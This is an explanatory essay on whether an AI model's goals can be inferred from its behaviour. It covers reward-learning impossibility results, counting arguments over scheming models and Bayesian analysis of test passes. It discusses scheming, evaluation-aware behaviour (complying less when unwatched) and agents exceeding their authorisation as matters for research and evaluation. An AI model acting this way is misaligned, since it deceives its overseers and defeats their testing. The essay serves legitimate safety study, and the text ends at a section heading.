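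| Planner | Reward for eating | Reward for leaving | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: eats whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | She wants nothing and eats anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | She wants to eat and does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | She wants to leave it and does the opposite |

The greedy pair looks sensible in this case, but its reward is always 1 for whatever the person did in a situation and 0 for anything else, so it can never describe an action as a mistake. If the guest reaches for the sugar and pours salt, the pair implies that she wanted salt. The anti-greedy pair describes every action as a mistake.

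Suppose the cook considers just two rewards, "wants to eat" and "wants to leave it", and four planners: greedy, anti-greedy, "always eat" and "always leave". If the diner wants to eat, she eats under the greedy planner and under "always eat". If she wants to leave the food, she eats under the anti-greedy planner and under "always eat". When all four planners are equally likely, she eats with probability one half under either reward. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the cook learns nothing about what she wants by seeing her eat.

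If he instead gives the greedy planner a probability of 0.90, the anti-greedy one 0.02 and the other two 0.04 each, the likelihood ratio is 0.94/0.06, or about 16, in favour of "wants to eat". The strength of the evidence therefore depends entirely on his beliefs about the planner.

### Why a simplicity prior does not help

In ordinary learning, a simplicity prior can work because a simple but wrong rule eventually makes a wrong prediction. The guest who gave "always tasty" a probability of one in a million only had to wait for enough evidence. Waiting doesn't help the cook, because all pairs that fit the guest's full policy predict exactly the same actions, so no observation can change their relative probabilities.

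Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. No planner-reward pair that fits the policy can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. The degenerate pairs are hardly any longer than the policy. For example, the indifferent planner is the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. These pairs are therefore among the shortest that fit.

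A similar trick reverses any reward. Let $-p$ be the planner that flips the sign of its reward and then plans as $p$ would. The pair $(-p, -R)$ gives the same policy as $(p, R)$ because the two reversals cancel, and its description is longer by little more than two minus signs. If $(p, R)$ is the true pair and the guest loves oatmeal, then under $(-p, -R)$ she hates it and always acts against her wishes.

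The theorem that the degenerate pairs exist needs no special conditions, but the claims about their length depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language $c$-reasonable if turning any pair into its degenerate or reversed versions adds at most $c$ bits. They prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the shortest pair that fits, and that a pair and its reversal differ by at most $c$ bits. Ordinary languages plausibly qualify for a small $c$, since the conversions take only a few lines of code, but this step is semi-formal because "small" has no exact meaning. A ten-bit difference corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1, so the prior could strongly favour a reward over its opposite, though the result gives no reason to expect it to favour the right one.

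Finally, they conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is much longer than the shortest ones. They argue that such a pair must specify the exact strength of every bias. For instance, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures and even within one person, so choosing a reasonable pair seems to require information that is not in the policy. If the reasonable pair were 400 bits longer than the indifferent one, the prior would favour the indifferent pair by a factor of about $10^{120}$, and no behaviour could reverse this.

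The conjecture may be false. If people's behaviour comes from a planner and a reward, running that planner on that reward could be the shortest way to produce it. But the true pair would then be only about as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity still would not be enough to identify it.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, while limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting running time doesn't remove the degenerate pairs, although for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs the proof requires that the planner can read the reward's program.

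### The cost of not knowing the reward

Suppose a waiter has to act on the guest's behalf without knowing her reward. His regret is the reward that the best policy would have earned minus what his own policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by which every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

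Whatever the waiter does, there is some reward for which his regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

The proof pairs each reward with its negative. Suppose under $R$ the best policy earns $M$, the worst earns $m$, and the waiter's policy earns $V$. His regret is $M - V$. Under $-R$ the best policy earns $-m$ and his earns $-V$, so his regret is $V - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so one of them must be at least half of that. For example, suppose serving oatmeal is worth 1 and not serving it −1, or the reverse. A waiter who always serves has a regret of 0 or 2, while one who tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 either way. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example, in which an agent that may be rewarded for being in one of two states or the other can do no better than alternate between them, and so loses half the attainable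 value.

Armstrong and Mindermann write that without assumptions about a person's rationality, all attempts to optimise her reward are "essentially futile". Their bound is weaker than that, because it concerns the worst possible reward, which the waiter may think very unlikely. But to think so, he needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that he cannot deduce from observation alone. They compare this to Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions. This agreement doesn't show that the shared inductive bias is justified.

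### Assuming competence

The most common normative assumption is that people are roughly competent at getting what they want. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much depends on this assumption. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator, some short-sighted or overconfident, moving around small grids with rewards on certain squares. A neural network then had to learn both how the demonstrators planned and what the rewards were from 8,000 demonstrations.

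Assuming that a demonstrator plans the same way in every grid is not enough to identify its rewards, because an agent that minimises the reversed rewards would behave exactly as the demonstrator does. Shah and colleagues first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then let it adjust to the demonstrations. Planning with the rewards it inferred earned 86 per cent of the maximum reward on average, compared with less than 3 per cent without the initial training.

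The network that did not start from optimal planning was nevertheless better at predicting behaviour. For an optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72 per cent of the moves in new grids with the walls rearranged, against 64 per cent for the network that did. A network can therefore predict an agent's behaviour accurately and still give an almost worthless account of its goals, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

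An observer who knows the planner exactly can infer much more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents that choose better actions more often, with a known amount of randomness. With $n$ situations and $k$ actions, the reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The observed frequencies of the actions fix only $n(k-1)$ of them, and $n$ remain free because an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for what it leads to later, as with the table by the kitchen. Cao and colleagues prove that watching the agent in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for checking whether a set of observations is enough.

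For some purposes, the assumed planner doesn't have to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who assumes a standard form of noisy competence can still find the agent's best policy when the noise takes another form, provided the agent chooses the best actions most often in every situation. This result holds only in the environment where the observer watched the agent.

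A slight change in how actions lead to outcomes can make the inferred reward useless. Suppose a button delivers a hot bowl or a cold one with equal chance, and the guest presses it as if it were worth 0.5. Hot bowls might be worth 1,000 to her and cold ones −999, or the other way round, since both average 0.5. If the chance of a hot bowl rises to 51 per cent, the button is worth about 20 under the first reward and about −19 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that after any such change, two rewards that fit the observed behaviour can differ as much as their measure allows.

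### Bounds on choices in a new environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about an agent's choices in an environment where nobody has seen it act. They make strong assumptions about the agent's competence, namely that it has a model of how the world works, chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model, and has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the training environment. They also assume that the observer can see the utility the agent is pursuing.

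In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, and wants patients to recover. It will now treat people whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a certain level, $z$. Let $P_A(z, \text{well})$ be the share of all training patients who had that level and recovered when given A, and let $P_B(z, \text{ill})$ be the share who had it and did not recover when given B. The observer can rule out B if and only if

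$$P_A(z, \text{well}) + P_B(z, \text{ill}) > 1.$$

In training, 40 per cent of patients had this blood pressure. Treatment A cured all of them and B only half, so the sum is $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$, and the observer can't rule out B. Patients who had level $z$ naturally may differ from those who will have it only because of the drug, and the system may believe that B is better for the latter. The observer knows only that the system expects choosing A over B to change the probability of recovery by between −0.4 and 0.8.

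If 90 per cent of the training patients had level $z$, and A cured 95 per cent of them but B only 10 per cent, the sum would be about 1.67 and the observer could rule out B. Neither term can be larger than the share of patients with level $z$, so if at most half of them had it, the observer cannot rule out either treatment, however much better one of them performed. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the system learns that something has changed but the observer doesn't know how, the observer can rule out nothing from the system's past behaviour.

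These results fix the agent's goal and leave its beliefs uncertain. An observer who knows the goal can infer the beliefs from enough experiments. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, A and B, when a hidden factor determines which one works. Suppose the experimenter sets the probability that the factor favours A, and the agent switches from B to A when this probability reaches 25 per cent. If each treatment works only when the factor favours it, the agent must believe that A is three times as effective as B, because $0.25 \times 3 = 0.75 \times 1$. This inference depends on knowing the agent's goal, just as Cao and colleagues' inference about rewards depends on knowing the planner.

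### From human preferences to trained models

Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with machines that must learn what people want in order to serve them, but someone evaluating a trained AI model usually wants to predict what it will do. If the evaluator knew the model's full policy, every planner-reward pair that fit it would give the same predictions, so the evaluator could use any of them.

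An evaluator knows only how a model behaved in tests. If hypotheses about its goals predict different behaviour outside those tests, further tests can decide between them, as with ordinary hypotheses about a target. But the evaluator may also want to know how the model will behave when its planner improves. Suppose the model never completes a certain harmful task. It may have a goal that conflicts with the task, or it may want to complete the task but lack the skill. Both explanations fit the failures, but they predict different behaviour from a more capable version of the model.

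Evaluators can also get evidence about a model that is hard to get about people. They can run copies of it in thousands of environments they choose, although this helps less if the model can tell that it is being tested. They can also examine its internal calculations. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this is useful with the example of Alice, a poker player who calls a bet with a very strong hand. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the algorithm that produced it is different. But to read the algorithm, an observer has to know which parts of it represent the cards, the opponent and the chance of winning.

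*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges an agent's actions against its internal beliefs as well as the facts. An agent that acts sensibly on a false belief may look incompetent, or seem to have a different goal, if its actions are judged only against the facts.

What developers rewarded in training is also evidence about a model's goal, but the model may have learned to pursue something that only correlates with the reward. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical system with its own idea of health, which counts as healthy at least 90 per cent of the patients who are officially well. This difference widens the range of its possible expected gain from choosing A over B from [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.64, 0.82]. If nothing is known about how the two ideas of health are related, the range is [−1, 1], and the system's behaviour gives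 no information about which it would choose.

An evaluator could try to learn about a model's planner from tasks where he knows its goal. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated demonstrators, and planning with the inferred rewards earned 89.5 per cent of the maximum reward on average. They knew the demonstrators' goals because they had specified those goals themselves. An evaluator who has only trained the model would first have to establish its goal on some tasks, and he can't do that from its behaviour alone.

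## Counting arguments and uniform priors over model goals

If tests cannot determine a model's goal, an evaluator might ask which goals were likely to begin with. One approach is to list the goals that would lead to good behaviour in training and see what most of them have in common. This counting argument is the closest of the arguments about model goals to a uniform average, and people mainly use it to argue that trained models will scheme.

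In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer has to understand that it is in training and want something beyond the current episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes it to do well. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25 per cent that a model trained by standard methods would be a schemer, if it were somewhat more capable than humans, pursued goals coherently and understood its situation.

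### Carlsmith's counting argument

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that would earn a high reward:

| Kind of model | What it wants | Why it collects coins |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins in this episode | It wants them |
| Misgeneralised model | Something that nearly always comes with the coins | It gets them along the way |
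| Reward seeker | Reward in this episode | They bring reward |
| Schemer | Almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips | Doing well now helps it gain power later |

His argument then has four steps:

1. Models of the first three kinds need fairly specific goals.
2. A schemer can have any of a very wide range of long-term goals.
3. So there are more possible schemers that do well in training than possible non-schemers that do.
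4. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Step 2 assumes that scheming works. In the most common account, a model behaves well so that training won't change its goals. Carlsmith doubts that this would work reliably, because training might keep changing the goals anyway, and the power the model hopes to gain might come too late or be too unlikely to justify the effort. If scheming serves only unusually ambitious or patient goals, fewer goals belong on the list in step 2.

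Step 4 needs a prior. In what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, each model that earns a high reward is equally likely to result from training, so the largest class gets most of the probability. He isn't convinced, because the classes differ in ways that may affect which one training produces.

He compares the mistake to arguing that nobody will ever build a car because most arrangements of car parts are not cars. The counting argument avoids the crudest form of this mistake, since it counts only models that already do well in training. But training may also favour some of those models over others. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments to their parameters. If there are $2^{100}$ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each adjustment can halve the number of remaining goals, then 100 adjustments are enough to overcome the ratio. Carlsmith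 suggests that a very large training run may involve more than a million adjustments.

This calculation is only reassuring if something in training favours non-schemers. If both kinds of model earn the same reward equally easily, a million adjustments may not separate them. Carlsmith's main hope is that schemers earn it less easily, because they have to put effort into working out how to please their trainers and watching for chances to escape.

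He also imagines predicting where a man called Bob went to eat, in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Equal weights on restaurants give a probability of 10/11, or about 91 per cent, that he ate Chinese food. Equal weights on the two cuisines give 50 per cent. Someone who doesn't know which cuisine Bob prefers may be drawn towards the second answer, though Carlsmith thinks the number of restaurants still matters a little. In the same way, equal weights on the four kinds of model in the table give scheming a probability of 25 per cent, while equal weights on "schemer" and "non-schemer" give 50 per cent. (Carlsmith's own 25 per cent is an overall judgement and doesn't come from dividing by four.)

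The version that persuades Carlsmith is the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to be a schemer and still earn a high reward, so without a strong reason to think that training will avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters. Carlsmith doesn't give similar weight to the possibility that a model behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that depends on one peculiar goal. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and worries that it may move him partly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

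### The same reasoning applied to overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) answer with a parody of the counting argument. Trained networks usually generalise well, but the parody implies that they should overfit. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on inputs outside its training data. So there are more networks that overfit, and on this reasoning we should expect training to produce one.

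Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. The training set had 992 problems, and about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions answer all of those correctly. By the counting proof of the no-free-lunch theorem, these functions answer an average of one in 19,999 unseen problems correctly. The share of them that get at least half of the unseen problems right is roughly $10^{-185{,}000{,}000}$. The network nevertheless generalised to unseen problems.

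Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. The researchers deliberately trained networks to behave this way. These networks did no better than chance on new data, though their parameters were often close to those that ordinary training finds. In one experiment, ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data, while bad networks with similar parameters stayed below 53 per cent. Wider networks can represent more functions, including more bad ones, but they usually generalise better than narrow ones. Gradient descent is therefore very different from drawing at random from the functions that fit the training data.

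Belrose and Pope blame the counting argument's failure on the principle of indifference, whose results depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. They think the hazy argument relies on it too, since there are also "lots of ways" to overfit. They put the probability that future systems will start scheming spontaneously at 0.1 per cent or less. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, agrees that the counting argument provides roughly no evidence.

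Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are the right things to count. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle of indifference only to whatever explains everything else. That might justify counting goals instead of behaviours if a model had a slot for its goal and a separate engine that could pursue any goal placed there. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce this design, because such a general engine is inefficient. They think a network instead learns habits for particular situations, which people may later describe as a goal. Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain some behaviour, as when a person books a flight to New York because she wants to be there. Whether trained models have explicit goals of this kind is an empirical question.

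### Functions or programs

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had made his own counting argument in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He compared three kinds of well-behaved model to Christ, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal. There is essentially only one Christ, who wants exactly what God wants. There are more Luthers, who follow the Bible but can interpret it in different ways. There are many more Pascals, who can care about anything and behave well because they expect punishment otherwise.

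In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger objected that they counted the wrong things in their parody. Suppose some data points lie on a line. Only one line passes through them, while a memorised list of them can be continued in many ways. But many different programs can also be written for that line.

Suppose a program fills 1,000 bits of memory. The line takes 100 bits and the other 900 can be anything, so $2^{900}$ programs compute it. A memorised list takes 600 bits, which leaves at most $2^{400}$ programs that use one. Programs that compute the line outnumber those that memorise by a factor of at least $2^{500}$, even though the memorising programs compute far more different functions. Counting programs therefore predicts generalisation, and the parody doesn't work against an argument that counts them.

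This count is another form of the simplicity prior, since short programs leave more bits free. Steven Byrnes, in another comment on the essay, calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". If so, the number of alternatives matters little once we know their weights. Another reader points out that almost all guesses about a coin's bias are wrong, yet after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

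A count of programs does not obviously favour schemers. Suppose a model already has a million concepts and its goal is a pointer to one of them, which takes about 20 bits. A non-schemer needs the right pointer, while a schemer can have any, so there are about a million schemers for every non-schemer. But if a schemer also needs 30 bits of extra code to work out that it should please its trainers, non-schemers outnumber schemers by about a thousand to one. Byrnes would reply that any very capable model can already plan and deceive, so a schemer may need almost no extra code. Carlsmith thinks schemers save few bits, because both kinds of model have to understand concepts such as honesty and reward.

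Nobody knows how many models of each kind there are, and gradient descent doesn't pick programs at random. Many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function, so even "only one Christ" can't be a count of settings. Hubinger acknowledges that he has no airtight proof that deception is likely and that many of his assumptions could be wrong. His reply refutes the parody, but it doesn't establish which kind of model is more common among programs or parameter settings.

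### What an uninformed person should expect

Carlsmith's reply to Belrose and Pope returns to Bob. This time the town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know nothing about his tastes. Carlsmith thinks a "hefty" probability for Chinese food is sensible, and asks what better prior his critics can offer. Now suppose we learn that Bob recently went golfing, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrong about his leisure, but that is little evidence about where he eats.

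The fact that networks don't overfit shows that training has strong biases, but not that those biases work against scheming. A schemer has not overfitted in the usual sense, because it pursues the same goal competently inside and outside training. Anyone who uses the lack of overfitting as evidence against scheming needs to identify a bias that prevents both.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem of dividing up the possibilities. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. That probability is 1/3 if one chooses the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one chooses a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one chooses the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "At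 random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the chord is drawn, and the post argues that the same is true of a "random" AI goal.

One reader objects that the choice hardly matters here, because almost any reasonable way of weighting goals gives friendly ones a tiny share unless someone deliberately builds human values into the weights. The author answers that this is itself a counting argument, applied to ways of weighting goals, and compares it with one from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce little more than a blob of brain. Yet natural selection has produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs.

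The comparison shows that something rare among the possibilities can still be common among the results. It doesn't show that training favours harmless goals, and the author says we don't know how hard it would be to create a selection process that does. The author also accepts that counts provide some evidence, but says this evidence is weaker the less the counts reflect how developers train these systems.

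### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

The no-free-lunch theorems show what follows from a uniform prior, but they give no reason to adopt one. The addition example shows that this prior fits neural networks badly.

That prior would not support the argument for scheming either, because a model that gives random answers outside its training data would not gain power or pursue paperclips. The counting argument assumes that the model is competent and spreads probability over its possible goals, and no theorem supports doing so.

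The theorems give equally little support to the view that good behaviour outside training is the default. That view also relies on an inductive bias in training, which needs evidence. Networks' success on ordinary tasks is evidence for such a bias, but that evidence has to carry over to models that understand their own training.

Belrose and Pope briefly suggest two biases that might make scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Deep networks also work rather like collections of shallower ones, which should make long chains of reasoning difficult. The second point is weaker now that many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, because the whole chain no longer has to fit into one pass through the network. Both are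 the right kind of evidence, but neither comes close to supporting a probability of 0.1 per cent, and nor does rejecting the counting argument, which only removes one reason for a high probability.

### What training selects

An early experiment shows how much training conditions can matter. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had both fitted the training levels. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay points out that placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to fix this. A vast number of strange rules would still have fitted the changed training set, but the agents learned to go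 for the coin.

Those agents were small and knew nothing about their own training, so they could not have schemed. More recent work examines what training selects in language models. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* starts from the observation that AI assistants can seem surprisingly human. The theory, summarised in *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026), is that a language model learns to simulate thousands of characters in pretraining, and that further training selects one of them as the assistant.

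If this is right, the candidates are characters of the kind found in human writing, and they are far from equally likely. The theory would explain why training a model on harmful code can make it malicious in general, but training it on prompts that explicitly ask for such code does not. The model writes harmful code in both cases, but the code suggests a malicious character only when the prompt didn't ask for it. Counting the goals that fit the code, without considering the prompts, wouldn't reveal this difference. The theory still doesn't rule out scheming, since human writing contains many schemers.

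*Physics of RL* takes another approach, using a toy model of reinforcement learning in varied environments to explore the idea that training strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to rewarded behaviour. Suppose an agent practises 100 kinds of task. A motive that helps with only one task gets stronger only when the agent practises that task, while a motive such as "find out what earns reward, and do that" can get stronger in all 100, provided that what the agent learns in one task carries over to the others. A motive may also come to dominate because it helps the agent improve faster, even if it leads to poor performance at first. In Carlsmith's table, reward seeking involves a single specific goal, so a count of goals gives it very little weight, yet this kind of training might favour it.

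*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models selection among copies of an agent that has to choose between a task and another objective. In each generation, all copies face the same conditions, and people keep only those that made the choice they wanted. Suppose people want the task done in 80 per cent of generations. In a simple version, where every copy that people keep leaves the same number of successors, a group of copies that each do the task with probability $f$ grows in the long run at a rate proportional to

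$$f^{0.8}(1-f)^{0.2}.$$

This is highest when $f$ is 0.8. A group that always does the task dies out in the first generation that calls for the other choice. Selection on the group therefore favours copies that do the task only 80 per cent of the time, although a single copy would maximise its own chance of survival in each generation by always doing it. The model predicts what the copies do but does not specify their goals.

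Experimental evidence also suggests that selection can strengthen a tendency towards scheming. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), researchers gave a model traits that might lead it to scheme, but no examples of scheming. In all three test environments, the model followed a company's policy less often when it believed that nobody was watching. When the researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, the gap between watched and unwatched behaviour grew, and the model reasoned more about how to deal with oversight. A model that complies to avoid being shut down earns the same reward as one that complies out of respect for the policy, so training can strengthen either motive. Because the researchers supplied the traits, the experiment doesn't show how often such a tendency would arise in ordinary training.

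*From Personas to Intentions* proposes looking inside models and intervening on them to tell apart motives that produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to find out whom a model is trying to please. The researchers trained one version of an OpenAI model to serve the user, another to serve the grader and a third to serve OpenAI's leadership. Since they know whom each version serves, they can check whether the method gives the right answer.

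## Choosing a prior over goals when evaluating a model

Before a developer releases a model, an evaluator tests it and tries to predict how it will behave in deployment. We can treat this as a learning problem of the kind the no-free-lunch theorems describe, with the evaluator as the learner. The inputs are situations, and the output is what the model does in each, simplified here to "acceptable" or "harmful". The tested situations are the training set, and situations that come up only in deployment are the unseen inputs. Each hypothesis about the model's goals is a target, because it predicts the model's behaviour in every situation.

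The counting proof also applies here, so an evaluator who gave equal weight to every pattern of behaviour would learn nothing from the tests about untested situations. But using that prior means assuming that the model behaves at random, which is false for a model with a goal.

### Where evaluation differs from the theorems

The evaluator usually has more evidence than the hotel guest. He may know how the developers trained the model, and he can often examine its training data and its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. A model's weights determine its behaviour in every situation, so they don't meet the condition in Wolpert's theorem that the data must give no information about unseen outputs. Nobody can yet read a large model's goals from its weights, but even a partial reading is evidence that the theorem doesn't cover.

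The evaluator can also choose which tests to run, but this helps only if the evaluator's hypotheses connect the model's behaviour in one situation with its behaviour in another, as hypotheses about goals do.

Oatmeal tastes the same whether or not the guest is testing it, but a model may behave differently if it picks up cues that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness. Without it, the evaluator could draw tests at random from deployment and use a hold-out bound, which needs no prior over goals. If the model passed all of 1,000 such tests, he could say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in less than about 0.3 per cent of cases. If the model can tell tests from real use, the bound covers only its behaviour in tests.

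### What a thousand passes are worth

Suppose the evaluator considers two hypotheses. Under the good one, the model always passes. Under the bad one, it hides its goal but slips in a share $s$ of tests, independently each time. By Bayes' rule, $n$ passes in a row multiply the odds for the good goal by the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)^n}.$$

If the bad goal never shows in tests, $s$ is zero and the ratio is 1, so 1,000 passes don't change the odds. If it shows in 0.5 per cent of tests, a model with the bad goal has a 0.0067 probability of passing all 1,000. Passing them all therefore raises the odds for the good goal by a factor of about 150, from 1:1 to about 150:1, or from 99:1 to about 14,900:1. The table gives the probability of the bad goal after 1,000 passes, for two priors.

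| Slip rate | Odds for the good goal multiplied by | Bad goal, if 50% before | Bad goal, if 1% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1.1 | 48% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 27% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 150 | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| 1% | 23,200 | 0.004% | 0.00004% |

Moving from the first prior to the second changes the odds by a factor of 99 in every row. Raising the slip rate from 0.5 to 1 per cent changes them by a factor of 154. With 1,000 tests, a slip rate above a few tenths of a per cent therefore matters more than the prior. Below about 0.1 per cent, the tests contribute little, and the evaluator's conclusion depends mostly on the prior.

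Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for models that meet his conditions, while Belrose and Pope put it at 0.1 per cent or less. Their odds differ by a factor of at least 333. If both assumed that a schemer would slip on 0.5 per cent of tests, 1,000 passes would lower their estimates to about 0.2 per cent and 0.0007 per cent. Both might then agree to release the model, although their odds would still differ by the same factor. If they thought a schemer would never slip, the passes would not change either estimate.

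An evaluator rarely knows the slip rate, and his uncertainty about it limits what he can learn. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model with the bad goal could recognise and pass every test. Then the probability of a perfect record under the bad goal is at least 0.1, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10, however many tests the model passes.

The formula also assumes that tests are independent. In one audit, Anthropic researchers generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. At a slip rate of 0.5 per cent, 2,100 independent passes would multiply the odds by about 37,000. If transcripts from the same instruction always had the same result, the factor would be only 33.

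OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, gives a real example of a perfect record. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Just 20 independent clean runs would multiply the odds against Astra's having Sol's tendency by about 480,000. But they would hardly count against the hypothesis that Astra stays within its limits only in tests of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and safety tests, acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

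A perfect record can even count against a model. Suppose a harmless model would make an innocent mistake in 0.1 per cent of tests, while a careful schemer would make none. The harmless model has a 0.37 probability of passing 1,000 tests, so a perfect record multiplies the odds of scheming by 2.7. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the system card, asks whether some of Astra's apparently better-aligned behaviour is good news or a warning sign. The answer depends on how likely that behaviour would be under each hypothesis, which we can't determine from the behaviour alone.

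### A theorem about hidden differences

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about the case where the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. It has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on cues that they are being tested.
3. Two of the hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every tested interaction but different behaviour elsewhere.

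Therefore, no procedure that uses only the test results can tell those two hypotheses apart. The probability of any test record depends only on how the evaluator's messages arise and how the model responds to them. Both are the same under the two hypotheses, so every possible record is equally probable under each.

The third assumption is close to the conclusion itself, so the theorem is easy to prove and hard to dispute. Like the claim that there is no universal learner, the theorem shows that something is possible, but not how probable it is. It also concerns a fixed set of tests, and a different set might distinguish the same two hypotheses.

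Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails mark the bridge in all of the test layouts but in only half of the deployment layouts. One agent always avoids the lava, and another takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 runs per agent, the failure rates in the test layouts were 0.009 per cent for the first agent and 0.008 per cent for the second. In the deployment layouts, they were 0.024 and 48 per cent. Removing the guardrails from a few test layouts would have helped distinguish the agents, whereas more runs in the same layouts would not.

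He also trained a small, three-billion-parameter language model to give one harmless label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was deployed. With the original wording, it gave the intended label every time on new prompts. When he paraphrased the wording, it gave the intended label in only 15.9 per cent of cases and no valid label in two thirds. The switch depended more on particular words than on a general ability to recognise an evaluation.

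Santos-Grueiro concludes that a preference for simple solutions does not reliably rule out such switches, since about 1,500 training examples were enough to produce one. But he rewarded the switch directly, so the experiment shows that a model can learn this behaviour, not that ordinary training would favour it. An evaluator still needs other evidence to decide how probable it is.

A further result in the same paper limits how far behaviour can differ between tests and deployment. Let $I$ be the information that everything the model sees gives it about which of the two it is in, measured in natural units, where a certain answer to an even question is worth about 0.69. For any kind of response, the difference between its probability in tests and its probability in deployment is at most

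$$\sqrt{2I}.$$

If $I$ is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.1 points, the evaluator must reduce $I$ to 0.0000005. Realistic tests therefore help, but this bound can't rule out rare failures unless tests and real use are almost impossible to tell apart. Anthropic measures how realistic its automated audits are with a "realism win rate", which is based on how easily one can distinguish their transcripts from those of real use.

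### How often models recognise tests

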